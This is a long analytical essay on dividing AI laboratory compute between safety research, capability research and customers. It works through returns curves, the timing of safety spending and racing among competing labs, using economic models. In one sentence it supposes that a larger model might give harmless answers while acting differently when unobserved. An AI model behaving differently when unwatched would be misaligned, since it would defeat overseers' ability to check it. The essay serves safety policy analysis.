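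| Safety share | Curve A | Curve B, threshold at 20% | Curve B, threshold at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| 20% | 8.3 | 20 | −20 |
| 50% | −5.3 | −10 | −10 |

If the laboratory were sure of curve A, which has diminishing returns, it would choose 10 percent. Spending 20 percent instead loses 1.7 points if A is true, and gains 30 points if curve B, which has increasing returns, is true with the lower threshold. The larger budget is better on average if the chance of B is above 5.4 percent, so a laboratory that is 94 percent confident in diminishing returns should still choose 20 percent over 10.

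The advice reverses if the threshold is at 50 percent. The laboratory would give up 50 points to avert a loss of 40, so it should not try to reach the threshold. Money spent below the threshold is wasted if B is true, so a 6 percent chance of B now lowers the best share from 10 to 8.8 percent, and the share keeps falling as B becomes more likely.

To act on the possibility that safety research has a threshold, the laboratory needs some idea of where the threshold is and whether it has the resources to cross it. Suppose B has a 10 percent chance, and the threshold is at either 20 or 50 percent. The 20 percent budget beats the best small budget only if the lower threshold is about twice as likely as the higher one. Someone who finds threshold arguments persuasive but has no idea where the threshold is might reasonably spend less on safety because of them.

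People who would rather not assign probabilities to the curves can instead minimise the largest regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the true curve. With the threshold at 20 percent, a 10 percent share has a regret of 30 points if B is true, while a 20 percent share has a regret of at most 1.7 points, so the larger budget is again the better choice.

Gan uses this rule to choose fixed compute shares for the 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the lead case, the chosen rule gives safety 14.5 percent of compute. In the ten versions where safety research does not also speed up capability research, no other rule tested would have done better. In the three where it does, regret is as high as 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Safety compute causes less delay in those versions and costs customers less, so a regulator who had known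 about the spillover into capabilities would have chosen more of it. These results are encouraging for someone who doubts the productivity of safety research, but none of the 13 versions has a threshold like the one on curve B, where a mistake about shape does the most harm.

### Common errors

The best split depends on marginal returns, and the most tempting mistake is to compare average returns instead. Suppose safety is worth s^0.2 and capabilities are worth (1 − s)^0.8, where s is safety's share of compute. Total value is highest when safety gets 17 percent, because marginal returns are equal there. At that split the average return to safety is still four times the average return to capabilities. A laboratory that moved compute to safety until the averages matched would give safety 72 percent and lose 17 percent of the total value. *Resource Allocation for Statistical Estimation* (2014)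 covers a case from another field, in which an analyst divides resources among noisy sources of data. The best division in that case depends only on how much extra resources would improve each source, not on how good the source is at the start.

Totals can mislead in the same way. Growiec and Prettner calculate that even at the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the risk, a benevolent planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year to eliminate it. But that is the value of removing the risk entirely, and the next unit of research might reduce the risk very little.

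Another mistake is to average the best shares for different curves. The 8.1 percent of GDP that Jones reports for uncertain parameters is such an average. Each simulation finds the best spending for someone who knows its parameters, but a government must pick one level before knowing them. With a 6 percent chance of curve B and a threshold at 20 percent, the average of the two best shares is 10.6 percent, but the best single choice is 20 percent. Averaging each budget's net benefits across the curves, then picking the budget with the highest average, avoids this mistake.

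Costs and benefits also have to cover the same period, and Jones's March 2025 draft seems to get this wrong. The baseline recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, which costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point. The draft values remaining life at about 120 years of consumption, so the lower risk is worth only about 0.4 years of consumption, a quarter of the cost. The model appears to compare the whole value of a life with one year of reduced consumption, although consumption is reduced for ten years.

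If all ten years count, the best spending in the baseline is zero, and it becomes positive only when the risk is above about 2.4 percent. The draft's other recommended levels need the same correction. At the 5 or 10 percent risk that the median AI researcher gave in the survey Jones cites, the best spending in the corrected model is still high, at about 8 or 16 percent of GDP. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not give the exact right number.

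Extrapolation is the hardest error to avoid, because the best budget is often far from what anyone has tried. Jones illustrates this with a shortcut formula that treats the response curve as nearly straight. At half the baseline risk, the formula recommends about 10 percent of GDP, close to the model's exact answer of 8.3 percent. At the baseline risk, it recommends 40 percent, while the model's exact answer is 15.8 percent.

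The earlier result that safety should get 35 percent of compute has the same weakness. It assumes that an exponent of 1/2, taken from a laboratory with a 5 percent share, holds up to seven times that share. If research stopped reducing hazard any further at a 15 percent share, because good projects or supervisors ran out, a laboratory at 35 percent would get about 12 percent less value than one at 15 percent. A smaller step depends much less on the assumption. Going from 5 to 10 percent requires the exponent to hold only over a doubling of safety compute, and on the original curve it captures nearly half of the gain from going to 35 percent.

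## Deciding when to spend and whose compute to use

A laboratory divides its compute repeatedly. Its stock of chips grows every month, its models become more dangerous, and a safety result found early can protect every later model, so the same amount of safety compute can do much more good at one time than at another. What the laboratory gives up depends on whether it takes the chips from serving customers or from capability research.

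Gan's model covers both when to spend and whose compute to use. It comes from one recent working paper and relies mostly on assumed inputs, so its reasoning is more useful than its exact numbers.

### How the model works

The model covers one laboratory's progress from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed and with no regulation, this takes 18 months. The laboratory gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

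Capability rises from 0 to 1 over the period. The pace of progress grows with the square root of the compute used for capability research, and also as better models do the research. By the end, research with the same compute is ten times as fast as at the start. Progress is therefore slow for a year and then very fast, and the second half of the rise in capability happens in the last three months. Halving the share of compute for capability research would delay the finish by about four months.

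Safety research adds to the stock of knowledge, S, by the same square-root formula as before. When safety's share is 5 percent, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute.

The danger has two sources. A model in use is dangerous for every month that it operates, and each advance to a stronger model is dangerous however long it takes. In symbols,

hazard per month = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

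Here h is the monthly danger of operating the current model, and k is the danger of each unit of capability gained. Slowing down adds months of exposure to each model without changing the total danger from capability gains. It reduces overall risk only if the knowledge gained in the extra time lowers the danger by more than the extra exposure raises it.

A regulator chooses the shares of compute to minimise the risk of catastrophe, within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the laboratory. Customers may lose no more than a fixed amount of service, set in the main case at 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months.

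Gan values service by the square root of its quantity and quality, so cutting customers' share of compute from 45 percent to i reduces its value to them by a fraction 1 − √(i/45%). Cutting their share to 35.2 percent uses up the whole service budget. If capability research keeps its half of the compute, that leaves 14.8 percent for safety.

### Early knowledge protects more

Holding safety at 14.8 percent throughout lowers the risk from 75 to 57.7 percent. Other schedules lower it further for the same loss of service. The last row below uses the same equations as the others, but its schedule is not one of Gan's.

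| Safety's share of compute | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% until month 12, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by month 15 | 51.0% |
| 5% until month 12, then 21.4% | 69% |

Spending most of the safety compute early, which Gan calls front-loading, lowers the risk by a further 6.7 percentage points. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, front-loading lowers it to about 14 percent.

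Early research works better because 88 percent of the danger is still to come at month 12, when two thirds of the time has passed. It also takes less away from customers. They receive only about 43 percent of the period's value in the first 12 months, because the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models then. If the laboratory diverts a given share of compute from customers, they lose much less value in the first month than in the last.

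The best plan makes the next unit of compute equally valuable for safety and for customers at every date. With the model's square roots, this means that

safety compute / customer compute is proportional to (σ × A / V)²

where σ is safety productivity, A is the hazard still ahead and V is the value to customers of a given share of compute. In the baseline, σ is constant, A falls and V rises. By month 12, V is about 2.8 times its starting value, and the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should be about a tenth of what it was at the start.

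How sharply a laboratory should front-load safety research depends on how quickly returns diminish. If both safety and customer service had a returns exponent of 0.8 instead of 1/2, the square in the formula would become a fifth power, and the best plan would concentrate safety research in a shorter period. With steeply diminishing returns, the laboratory would spread the research out more.

The result also depends on how the model treats growth. Gan notes that in some economic models of existential risk, societies put more into safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them. Here the service budget weights a unit of service equally at every date, so with growth, taking compute from customers means a greater loss of service. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the period does. If the danger continued, late research would keep its value for longer,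 although in the baseline the ratio of safety to customer compute would still fall.

### Waiting for better AI researchers

Someone who expects AI agents to do most of the safety research might prefer to save compute until the agents are good at it. In the model, this would mean that σ rises with capability. The ratio of safety compute to customer compute should then increase over time only if σ grows faster than V/A.

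Gan shows that this requires safety productivity to rise more than 3.16-fold over the period. The value to customers depends on the square root of service quality, which rises 3.16-fold when quality rises tenfold. Productivity has to outpace that growth as well as the growth of compute and the shrinking of the danger ahead, so a 3.16-fold rise is far from sufficient. If productivity rises exponentially with capability, and the danger ahead shrinks as it does at full speed, productivity would have to rise about 16-fold before the best ratio increased at any date.

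That condition is hard to meet, because capability research in the same model becomes only ten times as fast for the same compute. Better AI models would have to speed up safety research more than capability research, but Chan and colleagues suspected the opposite.

However, the 16-fold figure relies heavily on the doubtful assumption that learning depends on safety's share of compute and not on the number of chips. A 5 percent share is eight times as many chips in month 18 as in the first month, but in the baseline it produces no more knowledge per month. If the learning that uses compute grew with the square root of the number of chips, a 3.4-fold rise in productivity would be enough for the ratio to increase at the start, and a ninefold rise would keep it increasing until capability was halfway to its final level. So the case for front-loading is weaker if safety research needs large experiments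 and the number it can run depends on the number of chips.

Early knowledge may also become outdated. In a companion paper, Gan asks when to start a 12-month pause in capability research, with the freed compute going to safety. In some versions, safety productivity triples over the period. In others, only half of what researchers learn at the beginning still protects against the strongest models.

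| Safety productivity | Early knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when productivity triples and half of the early knowledge fades, and even then by only three percentage points. The danger of waiting too long is greater. A short pause that begins after about month 16 raises the risk if safety keeps its usual 5 percent share during the pause.

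Both papers begin their analysis when AI already writes all the software, so "early" means early in that period. They do not settle whether a laboratory should spend on safety today or wait until then. Research done today could protect against all the danger ahead, but today's agents may be much less productive than those available when the period begins, and more of the results may be out of date by its end. A laboratory should spend now if it expects today's methods to carry over, but it has more reason to wait if it expects a new kind of AI to make them obsolete.

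### Money that can wait

A laboratory cannot store an unused hour of chip time. A philanthropist can invest money and spend it later, which makes the choice between now and later a different problem. Suppose that each year's research adds protection in proportion to that year's spending to the power a, and that investments earn a return r. There is also a probability p that dangerous AI arrives before next year's research can help. The best ratio of next year's spending to this year's is then

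((1 + r) × (1 − p))^(1/(1−a))

With a return of 8.5 percent, a funder should increase spending each year if p is below about 8 percent, and reduce it each year if p is higher. The exponent a determines how quickly spending should change. If (1 + r) × (1 − p) is 0.9, next year's spending should be 14 percent lower than this year's when a is 0.3, and 41 percent lower when a is 0.8. Steeply diminishing returns (a low a) are a reason to spread spending more evenly, even for a funder who expects dangerous AI soon.

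A more detailed model for donors, built in 2022, implied that they were spending too slowly. It divides spending between safety research and influence over AI developers, with guessed returns exponents of 0.3 and 0.2. In the model, the chance of a good outcome is an S-shaped function of how much research and influence donors have built up when human-level AI arrives. Under most assumptions about the arrival date and the problem's difficulty, the best plan was to spend between 5 and 35 percent of donors' capital each year during the 2020s, while actual spending was at most about 3 percent. The best spending rates were highest when the problem was assumed to be hard and the median arrival date was 2030.

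The S-shaped curve in this model gives some donors a reason to save that Gan's model doesn't. Donors with a lot of money should spend quickly, because they can soon reach the steep part of the curve. Poorer donors may do better to let their money grow until they can afford to reach it.

The percentages are uncertain because the model treats all donors as a single actor and handles other people's safety research poorly. An economist who reviewed it thought it contained errors large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of spending in the last months before AI arrives seemed to depend on whether the money was counted in dollars or millions of dollars, though the main results assumed no such spending. The model also assumed that donors' capital was growing at 20 percent a year, partly because of Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which collapsed soon afterwards. Its best plan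 was typically only 5 to 15 percent better than spending the return on capital and leaving the rest invested.

### Customers or capability research

In the schedules so far, all the extra compute for safety comes from customers. Taking it from capability research instead gives safety teams the same number of chips and also slows AI progress. Safety knowledge then has more time to build up before each new level of capability, but each model stays in use longer before a better-understood one replaces it.

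In Gan's baseline, the benefit of extra time is more than five times as large as the harm from extra exposure. A percentage point of compute taken from capability research therefore removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers. If safety research were less than about 16 percent as productive as in the baseline, taking compute from customers would remove more hazard. If safety research achieved nothing, a lasting cut in capability research would raise the risk. In one example from the companion paper, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, with safety at 25 percent, would then add 5.4 percentage points of risk.

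A pause differs from a lasting cut because compute keeps growing while the laboratory waits. In the same paper, Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learned anything, because the laboratory would resume with four times as many chips and pass through the most dangerous levels faster. This result depends on a faster advance being no more dangerous in total than a slower one. If rushing causes mistakes, such a pause could easily make things worse.

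Slower research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it finishes. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the finish by 0.11 months, or about three days. How much the delay matters depends on how many of the released chips customers can use. The table shows the effect of moving one more point of compute to safety when safety already has 14.8 percent.

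| Where the compute comes from | Cumulative hazard removed | Service lost, as a share of the 18-month total | Hazard removed per 1% of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.3% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the released chips | 0.041 | 2.1% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 0.041 | 1.2% | 0.035 |

If customers can use all the released chips, their share jumps from 35 to 95 percent at the finish. A delay then takes a lot of compute from them, so less is lost by using customers' compute than by using capability research's. If customers can use none of the released chips, their share rises only to the usual 45 percent, and less is lost by using capability research's compute. The two losses are equal when the customer share after the finish is 63.5 percent.

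This threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Break-even customer share |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 63.5% |
| Returns exponent for safety compute is 0.2, not 0.5 | 95% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute, not 50% | 97% |
| Pace of capability research is proportional to its compute | 41% |
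| Value to customers grows with the fourth root of service | 240% |
| Value to customers grows with service to the power 3/4 | 43% |
| Service budget is 34.5%, not 11.5% | 107% |

Safety keeps 5 percent of compute after the finish, so customers can have at most 95 percent. If the threshold is above 95 percent, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much customers can use.

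In the second row, with an exponent of 0.2, raising safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent speeds up learning by only 12 percent, compared with 36 percent in the baseline. Extra chips then help little, but slowing capability research still gives all the learning more time, including the part that needs no dedicated compute. So someone who believes that safety compute has steeply diminishing returns has a reason to prefer taking it from capability research rather than from customers.

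Steeper diminishing returns to customer service also favor capability research, since they make each further cut to customers' compute more harmful. Gan's square root implies that customers buy about 2 percent more AI services when the price falls by 1 percent. The short-run estimates Gan cites are just above 1 percent, which would mean that the value of service flattens much faster than a square root and that capability research should almost always be worthwhile. Customers may respond more over several years, though, as they build products around cheap AI.

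The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how compute is divided now. In the model, once capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute, taking from it gives up less than taking from customers, however much compute customers could use. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. That is plausible, but the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the share spent on research could be below 64 percent.

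At the baseline budget, however, the choice of source matters less than timing. The next table gives the lowest risk Gan found for each service budget. In every column except the first, the shares can change over time.

| Service budget | Customers pay, constant shares | Customers pay | Research may also pay, all released chips usable | Research may also pay, no released chips usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
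| 11.5% | 57.7% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Cutting capability research as well as customers' compute gains less than one percentage point when the budget is small, but 9 to 16 points when it is large, because customers then have little compute left to take. The best plans make the deepest cuts at the start of the period, when every later model benefits from the delay and the current model is not yet very dangerous.

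Gan gets a much more dramatic result in a version where customers go back to 45 percent of compute after the finish, even though they could use more. The best plan then delays the finish by almost ten months, gives customers 93 percent of compute in the meantime and appears to cut the risk to 38.6 percent on the smallest budget. Most of that gain comes from assuming that customers are worse off once the research is complete. This would be an easy mistake to make, so anyone using such a model should check what it assumes about the world after the dangerous period.

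### Committing before the technology is known

In Gan's 13 versions of safety research, a regulator who has to fix compute shares in advance loses little unless safety work also speeds up capability research. Across all the service budgets, including the larger ones, and all the assumptions about released chips, the largest loss was 0.28 percentage points of risk without that speedup, and between 5 and 8 points with it.

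Without spillover, the losses are small because safety research doesn't affect when new models arrive or how much service customers lose. The regulator knows in advance which rules keep delay and lost service acceptable, and the ranking of those rules is nearly the same in every version. With spillover, the delay and lost service from a rule are uncertain. Gan assumes that an hour of safety compute advances capabilities as much as a fifth of an hour of capability research. When safety has 14.5 percent of compute, progress is then about 2 percent faster and the laboratory finishes about six days early.

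Spillover itself does little harm in this example. The same rule leaves a risk of 58.7 percent with spillover and 58.1 percent without it. Most of the loss comes from missing the extra safety research that a regulator who knew about the spillover could have added, which would have lowered the risk to about 53 percent. In this model, finding out whether safety work advances capabilities is therefore worth more than finding out whether safety productivity is weak. But people who worry about spillover usually fear that it will shorten the time left for safety research by much more than six days, and a larger spillover could do that.

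All 13 versions use the same returns exponent, so these losses leave out uncertainty about the shape of the curve, which matters much more. With safety's share of compute held at 14.8 percent, Gan's equations give a risk of 69 percent if the exponent is 0.2, 57.7 percent if it is 0.5 and 32 percent if it is 1.

If safety gets a constant share of compute taken from customers' service, the shape of the returns to safety compute would not change the rule. Any increase in safety compute lowers the risk, so the regulator would spend the whole service budget. But the model takes that budget as given. Whether customers should give up 11.5 percent of their service, or 2 percent, or half, depends on how much safety they would get in return.

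The companion paper examines what a regulator could guarantee without knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to keep the monthly hazard under Gan's cap and delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. Meeting the cap requires halving the hazard 5.8 times. At the baseline productivity, a laboratory that put all its compute into safety would need 2.9 months per halving, or about 17 months in total. The limit on delay allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the baseline assumes, no plan can meet both limits.

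One plan comes close to that bound. The laboratory spends a year only on safety research, then develops new models at the usual pace, a year late. By then it has four times as many chips, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50, and the rest can go to safety. This works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value, and at that level it leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Customers would get nothing for 30 months and so lose about 13 percent of the value of five years' service. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the assumed value would need only 7.5 months of pure safety research, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of that value. Evidence about how well safety research works is therefore valuable even if it does not change the research. The plan also depends on early knowledge lasting. If half of it stopped applying as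 models improved, even the assumed productivity would be too low.

The returns exponent can determine whether the promise can be kept. The 17-month estimate assumes an exponent of 0.5, at which putting 20 times the usual share of compute into safety makes learning 2.7 times as fast. With an exponent of 1, learning would be 10.5 times as fast and the laboratory could gain the necessary knowledge in under five months. With an exponent of 0.2, it would need about 33 months, three more than the deadline allows.

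## How competition changes the split

The earlier calculation of the best split assumed that whoever pays for safety research gets all the benefit. A laboratory with rivals gets only part of the benefit, because its research lowers a risk that everyone shares. It also loses some of its lead when it moves compute out of capability research. For both reasons, it spends less on safety than the laboratories would choose if they decided together.

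A small extension of the earlier formula shows how much less. Suppose three identical laboratories each cause a third of the hazard, which falls as a power, b, of each laboratory's safety share. Each laboratory benefits from its own capabilities, again with an exponent of 1/2, and also competes for a prize. Its chance of winning is its share of the industry's capability compute. If the three agree on a common safety share, the answer is the same as for a single decision-maker, since one of them wins the prize whatever they choose. If each decides alone, it chooses the share s at which

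s / (1 − s) = b × h / 3.5

where h is the remaining hazard. A single decision-maker would divide by 0.5. The larger number is 3 × (1/2 + 2/3). The 3 is there because one laboratory's safety research acts on only a third of the hazard. The 2/3 is the percentage rise in a laboratory's chance of winning when its capability compute grows by 1 percent.

| b | Safety share if they decide together | Safety share if each decides alone | Risk if together | Risk if alone |
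|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28% | 7% | 63% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 12% | 41% | 60% |
| 1 | 31% | 13% | 20% | 41% |
| 2 | 22% | 12% | 7% | 21% |

Competition adds the most risk, about 20 percentage points, when b is between 1/2 and 1. It adds less when safety research achieves little, because neglecting it matters less, and when safety research works extremely well, because even a small share removes most of the danger. Without the prize, each laboratory would still devote just 19 percent to safety when b = 1/2, far below 35 percent.

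Laboratories that decided together would still ignore the harm to everyone else. They would also ignore part of the good they do, because customers gain more from AI than they pay for it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows when these two omissions cancel for a monopolist deciding when to release a model. The harm the company doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it does pay for, must equal its customers' gains divided by its profits. If customers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, for example, the company should be liable for a quarter of the harm. No company could pay a quarter of the cost of losing control of AI, so liability cannot make the omissions cancel for the worst outcomes.

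When two companies compete, the advantage of being first can lead them to release too early, even if liability is set correctly. Competition can also delay release when the companies' systems are so alike that they share the same flaws, because each may wait to learn from the other's release whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues find that this can happen when testing before release is imprecise. With precise testing, a race is the more likely problem.

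### How much faster rivals go

The takeoff model from the previous section had a single laboratory and represented its rivals by a 12-month limit on delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three laboratories into the same model. Each chooses a constant share of compute for capability research, keeps safety at 5 percent and uses the rest to serve customers. We can then ask how much a month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept the delay.

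Under a common rule that binds all three laboratories, the answer is 0.0025, which just compensates for receiving the profits a month later. A racing laboratory wants 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 again compensates for the delay in profits, 0.005 arises because the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, and 0.075 compensates for a worse chance of winning the prize. Gan derived the last figure by assuming that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research and working backwards to the prize incentive that would make them do so, so it is not evidence of how fiercely real laboratories compete.

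In this model, a laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one laboratory cuts capability research to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three made the same cut, the risk would fall to 6 percent, but the period would last 69 months instead of 18. A common rule that delayed the finish by at most 12 months would leave the risk at 47 percent.

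Laboratories can partly offset the benefit of a required minimum of safety compute by doing more capability research. Suppose a government makes every laboratory devote 25 percent of its compute to safety. If capability research stayed at half of all compute, the risk would fall to about 46 percent. But safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous, so the laboratories in the model raise capability research to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Real laboratories would probably respond less because, unlike those in the model, they need revenue from customers.

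The estimate also depends on Gan's square-root returns to safety compute. With a returns exponent of 0.2, the same requirement would leave a risk of about 68 percent. The exponent doesn't affect how much a month of delay must achieve, because that calculation holds safety's share at 5 percent.

### Cheaper compute

Governments can influence the price of compute through taxes and subsidies, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what that would do to safety. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance determines who wins, with each developer's chance equal to its share of total performance. Safety is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so a safety of 9 means a 90 percent chance. The two depend on compute as follows:

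performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B are constants, and α and β are returns exponents. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe. If θ is 0, performance doesn't affect the odds of safety, and if θ is 1, each 1 percent rise in performance lowers those odds by about 1 percent.

A developer receives the prize if it wins and nobody causes a disaster, and it pays for its compute either way. Each developer's best choice depends on what the others do, so Jensen and colleagues use a computer to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would change alone.

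When compute gets cheaper, developers buy more of it for both safety and performance. Doubling both amounts multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). For identical developers, cheaper compute therefore makes a disaster less likely only if α is greater than θβ. If θ is 1, safety must have a higher returns exponent than performance.

Solving their equations for two developers gives an example of each case. Here α and β are both 1/2, a developer loses only the prize if there is a disaster, and each developer has a 10 percent chance of causing one at the original price.

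| Price of compute | Chance of no disaster if θ = 0.5 | Chance of no disaster if θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the original | 82.9% | 79.4% |
| Original | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Twice the original | 78.9% | 82.5% |

A tax that doubles the price makes disaster less likely if θ is 1.5 and more likely if θ is 0.5. Safety's share of compute is a poor guide to which case applies. When the price halves, that share falls from 18 to 16 percent in the case where disaster becomes less likely, and rises from 22 to 24 percent in the case where disaster becomes more likely.

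Whether a tax on compute helps can also depend on α, the returns exponent for safety. If θ is 1.5 and β is 1/2, a tax helps when α is below 0.75 and does harm when it is above. So in this model, expecting steeply diminishing returns to safety compute is a reason to tax compute, and expecting nearly linear or increasing returns is a reason to subsidise it.

Nobody has measured θ for dangerous systems. Jensen and colleagues suggest that safety might keep up with performance, citing experiments in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. This is weak evidence about loss of control, because it may be easier for a larger model to learn to give harmless answers than for developers to find out what it would do unobserved. The paper's conclusions come from solving its model at many parameter values, not from mathematical proofs.

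A subsidy for one developer has less predictable effects than a price change for everyone. A large enough subsidy leaves rivals unable to compete, and the favoured developer can then afford to make a disaster very unlikely. But a small subsidy can make disaster more likely, because rivals may give up safety to catch up. People may react similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links players' unsafe choices to their position in the race, though this finding came from exploratory analysis of a short game in which only the players themselves were at risk.

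For the same reason, it can be a mistake to subsidise a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rival. The rival cuts its safety spending to keep up, and the more cautious developer may not be able to make up for it. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the work, concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising policy and that subsidies with conditions, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit, are preferable.

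### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

Companies may keep racing even when all of them would be better off if nobody did. Suppose ten companies have equal chances of winning a prize worth 100, each would lose 30 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if all ten race. The expected value for each company is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. A company that drops out might lower the chance of catastrophe to 28 percent, but it would give up any chance of the prize and its expected value would fall to −8.4, so it stays in the race.

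In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model companies that each divide their resources once between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed raises a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), while putting more into safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. As the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

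Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk reverses at the same critical number of companies. With few companies, more resources can make AGI safer, according to UChicago Harris (2026), because developers can put more into safety as well as capabilities. Limiting compute could then make the outcome worse. But if the returns to safety research had already flattened, more compute would bring AGI sooner and add little protection.

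Companies in such a race have a selfish reason to want rules that bind everyone. In September 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He could believe this and still expect OpenAI to lose if it slowed down alone.

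It is less clear whether one company's restraint spreads to its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to move slowly should make rivals slow down too. In Gan's model with three laboratories, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a laboratory would have without it, and they speed up if it is worth less.

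### A safety threshold that companies cannot move

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot invest in safety. They choose only how fast to develop, and they can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard may jump and can then grow with the distance from the threshold. A firm can therefore avoid all danger by pacing, or advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

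For example, suppose the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed, the hazard is constant above the threshold, and each unit of a firm's own capability raises the logarithm of its profit by 2, while each unit of its rival's lowers it by 1. Profits then grow faster by 0.5 per unit of time if both firms race than if both pace. If one firm will race anyway, the other's profits grow faster by 1 if it races too. Firms that start level at the threshold therefore cannot sustain pacing if the hazard is below 0.5, and permanent racing is not an equilibrium if the hazard is above 1. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. At a hazard of 0.9, the present value of each firm's profits is 16 percent higher if both pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will still race.

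Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide new models until it deploys them can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the intermediate range, firms can then keep pacing only if the delay before deployment is short enough. In the example, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

Faster safety progress favours pacing. If the threshold rises at 90 percent of the firms' top speed instead of half, the two hazard boundaries drop to 0.1 and 0.2, so a hazard of 0.3, which would have led to a race at half speed, now rules one out. This result depends on the hazard jumping at the threshold. If the hazard instead rises gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium however close the threshold's speed gets to the firms' top speed.

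Gan's model gives the opposite prediction about speed. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, racing laboratories raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, and the risk falls to 66 percent instead of the 63 percent it could have reached. The predictions differ because Fudenberg and Koh assume a level of capability that is completely safe. When that level rises faster, a firm gives up less growth by staying within it. Gan's model has no such level, so better safety research mainly makes speed less dangerous. A government that funds safety research should therefore expect the race to slow if a completely safe level exists, and to speed up somewhat if each safety advance only scales the danger down.

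### Leads that spread and work that causes delay

Redwood Research argues that a more powerful developer will spend more on safety. The argument relies on diminishing returns to capability and, in a race, on the developer keeping its advantage. Suppose a developer is three months ahead and makes a discovery that saves it four months. It could spend seven months on safety before a rival caught up. But if the rival soon learns of the discovery, the lead is back to three months and both will reach dangerous capabilities four months sooner. Redwood Research expects advances to spread through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

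A developer may also care less about the danger than its safety staff. Redwood Research suggests that staff could still bargain with it, for instance by threatening to quit. In the most efficient bargain, the developer accepts safety measures up to some total burden, and the staff choose the ones that improve safety the most within that limit.

One objection is that laboratories tolerate safety work only while it doesn't delay releases. Some safety researchers see this as an opportunity, because capability teams object much less to losing 5 percent of the compute than to a late release. A safety team that never asks for a delay can therefore get a lot of compute. Critics answer that this leaves the race unchanged and mainly gives the company good publicity. They point to the OpenAI team that was promised 20 percent of the company's compute and then disbanded.

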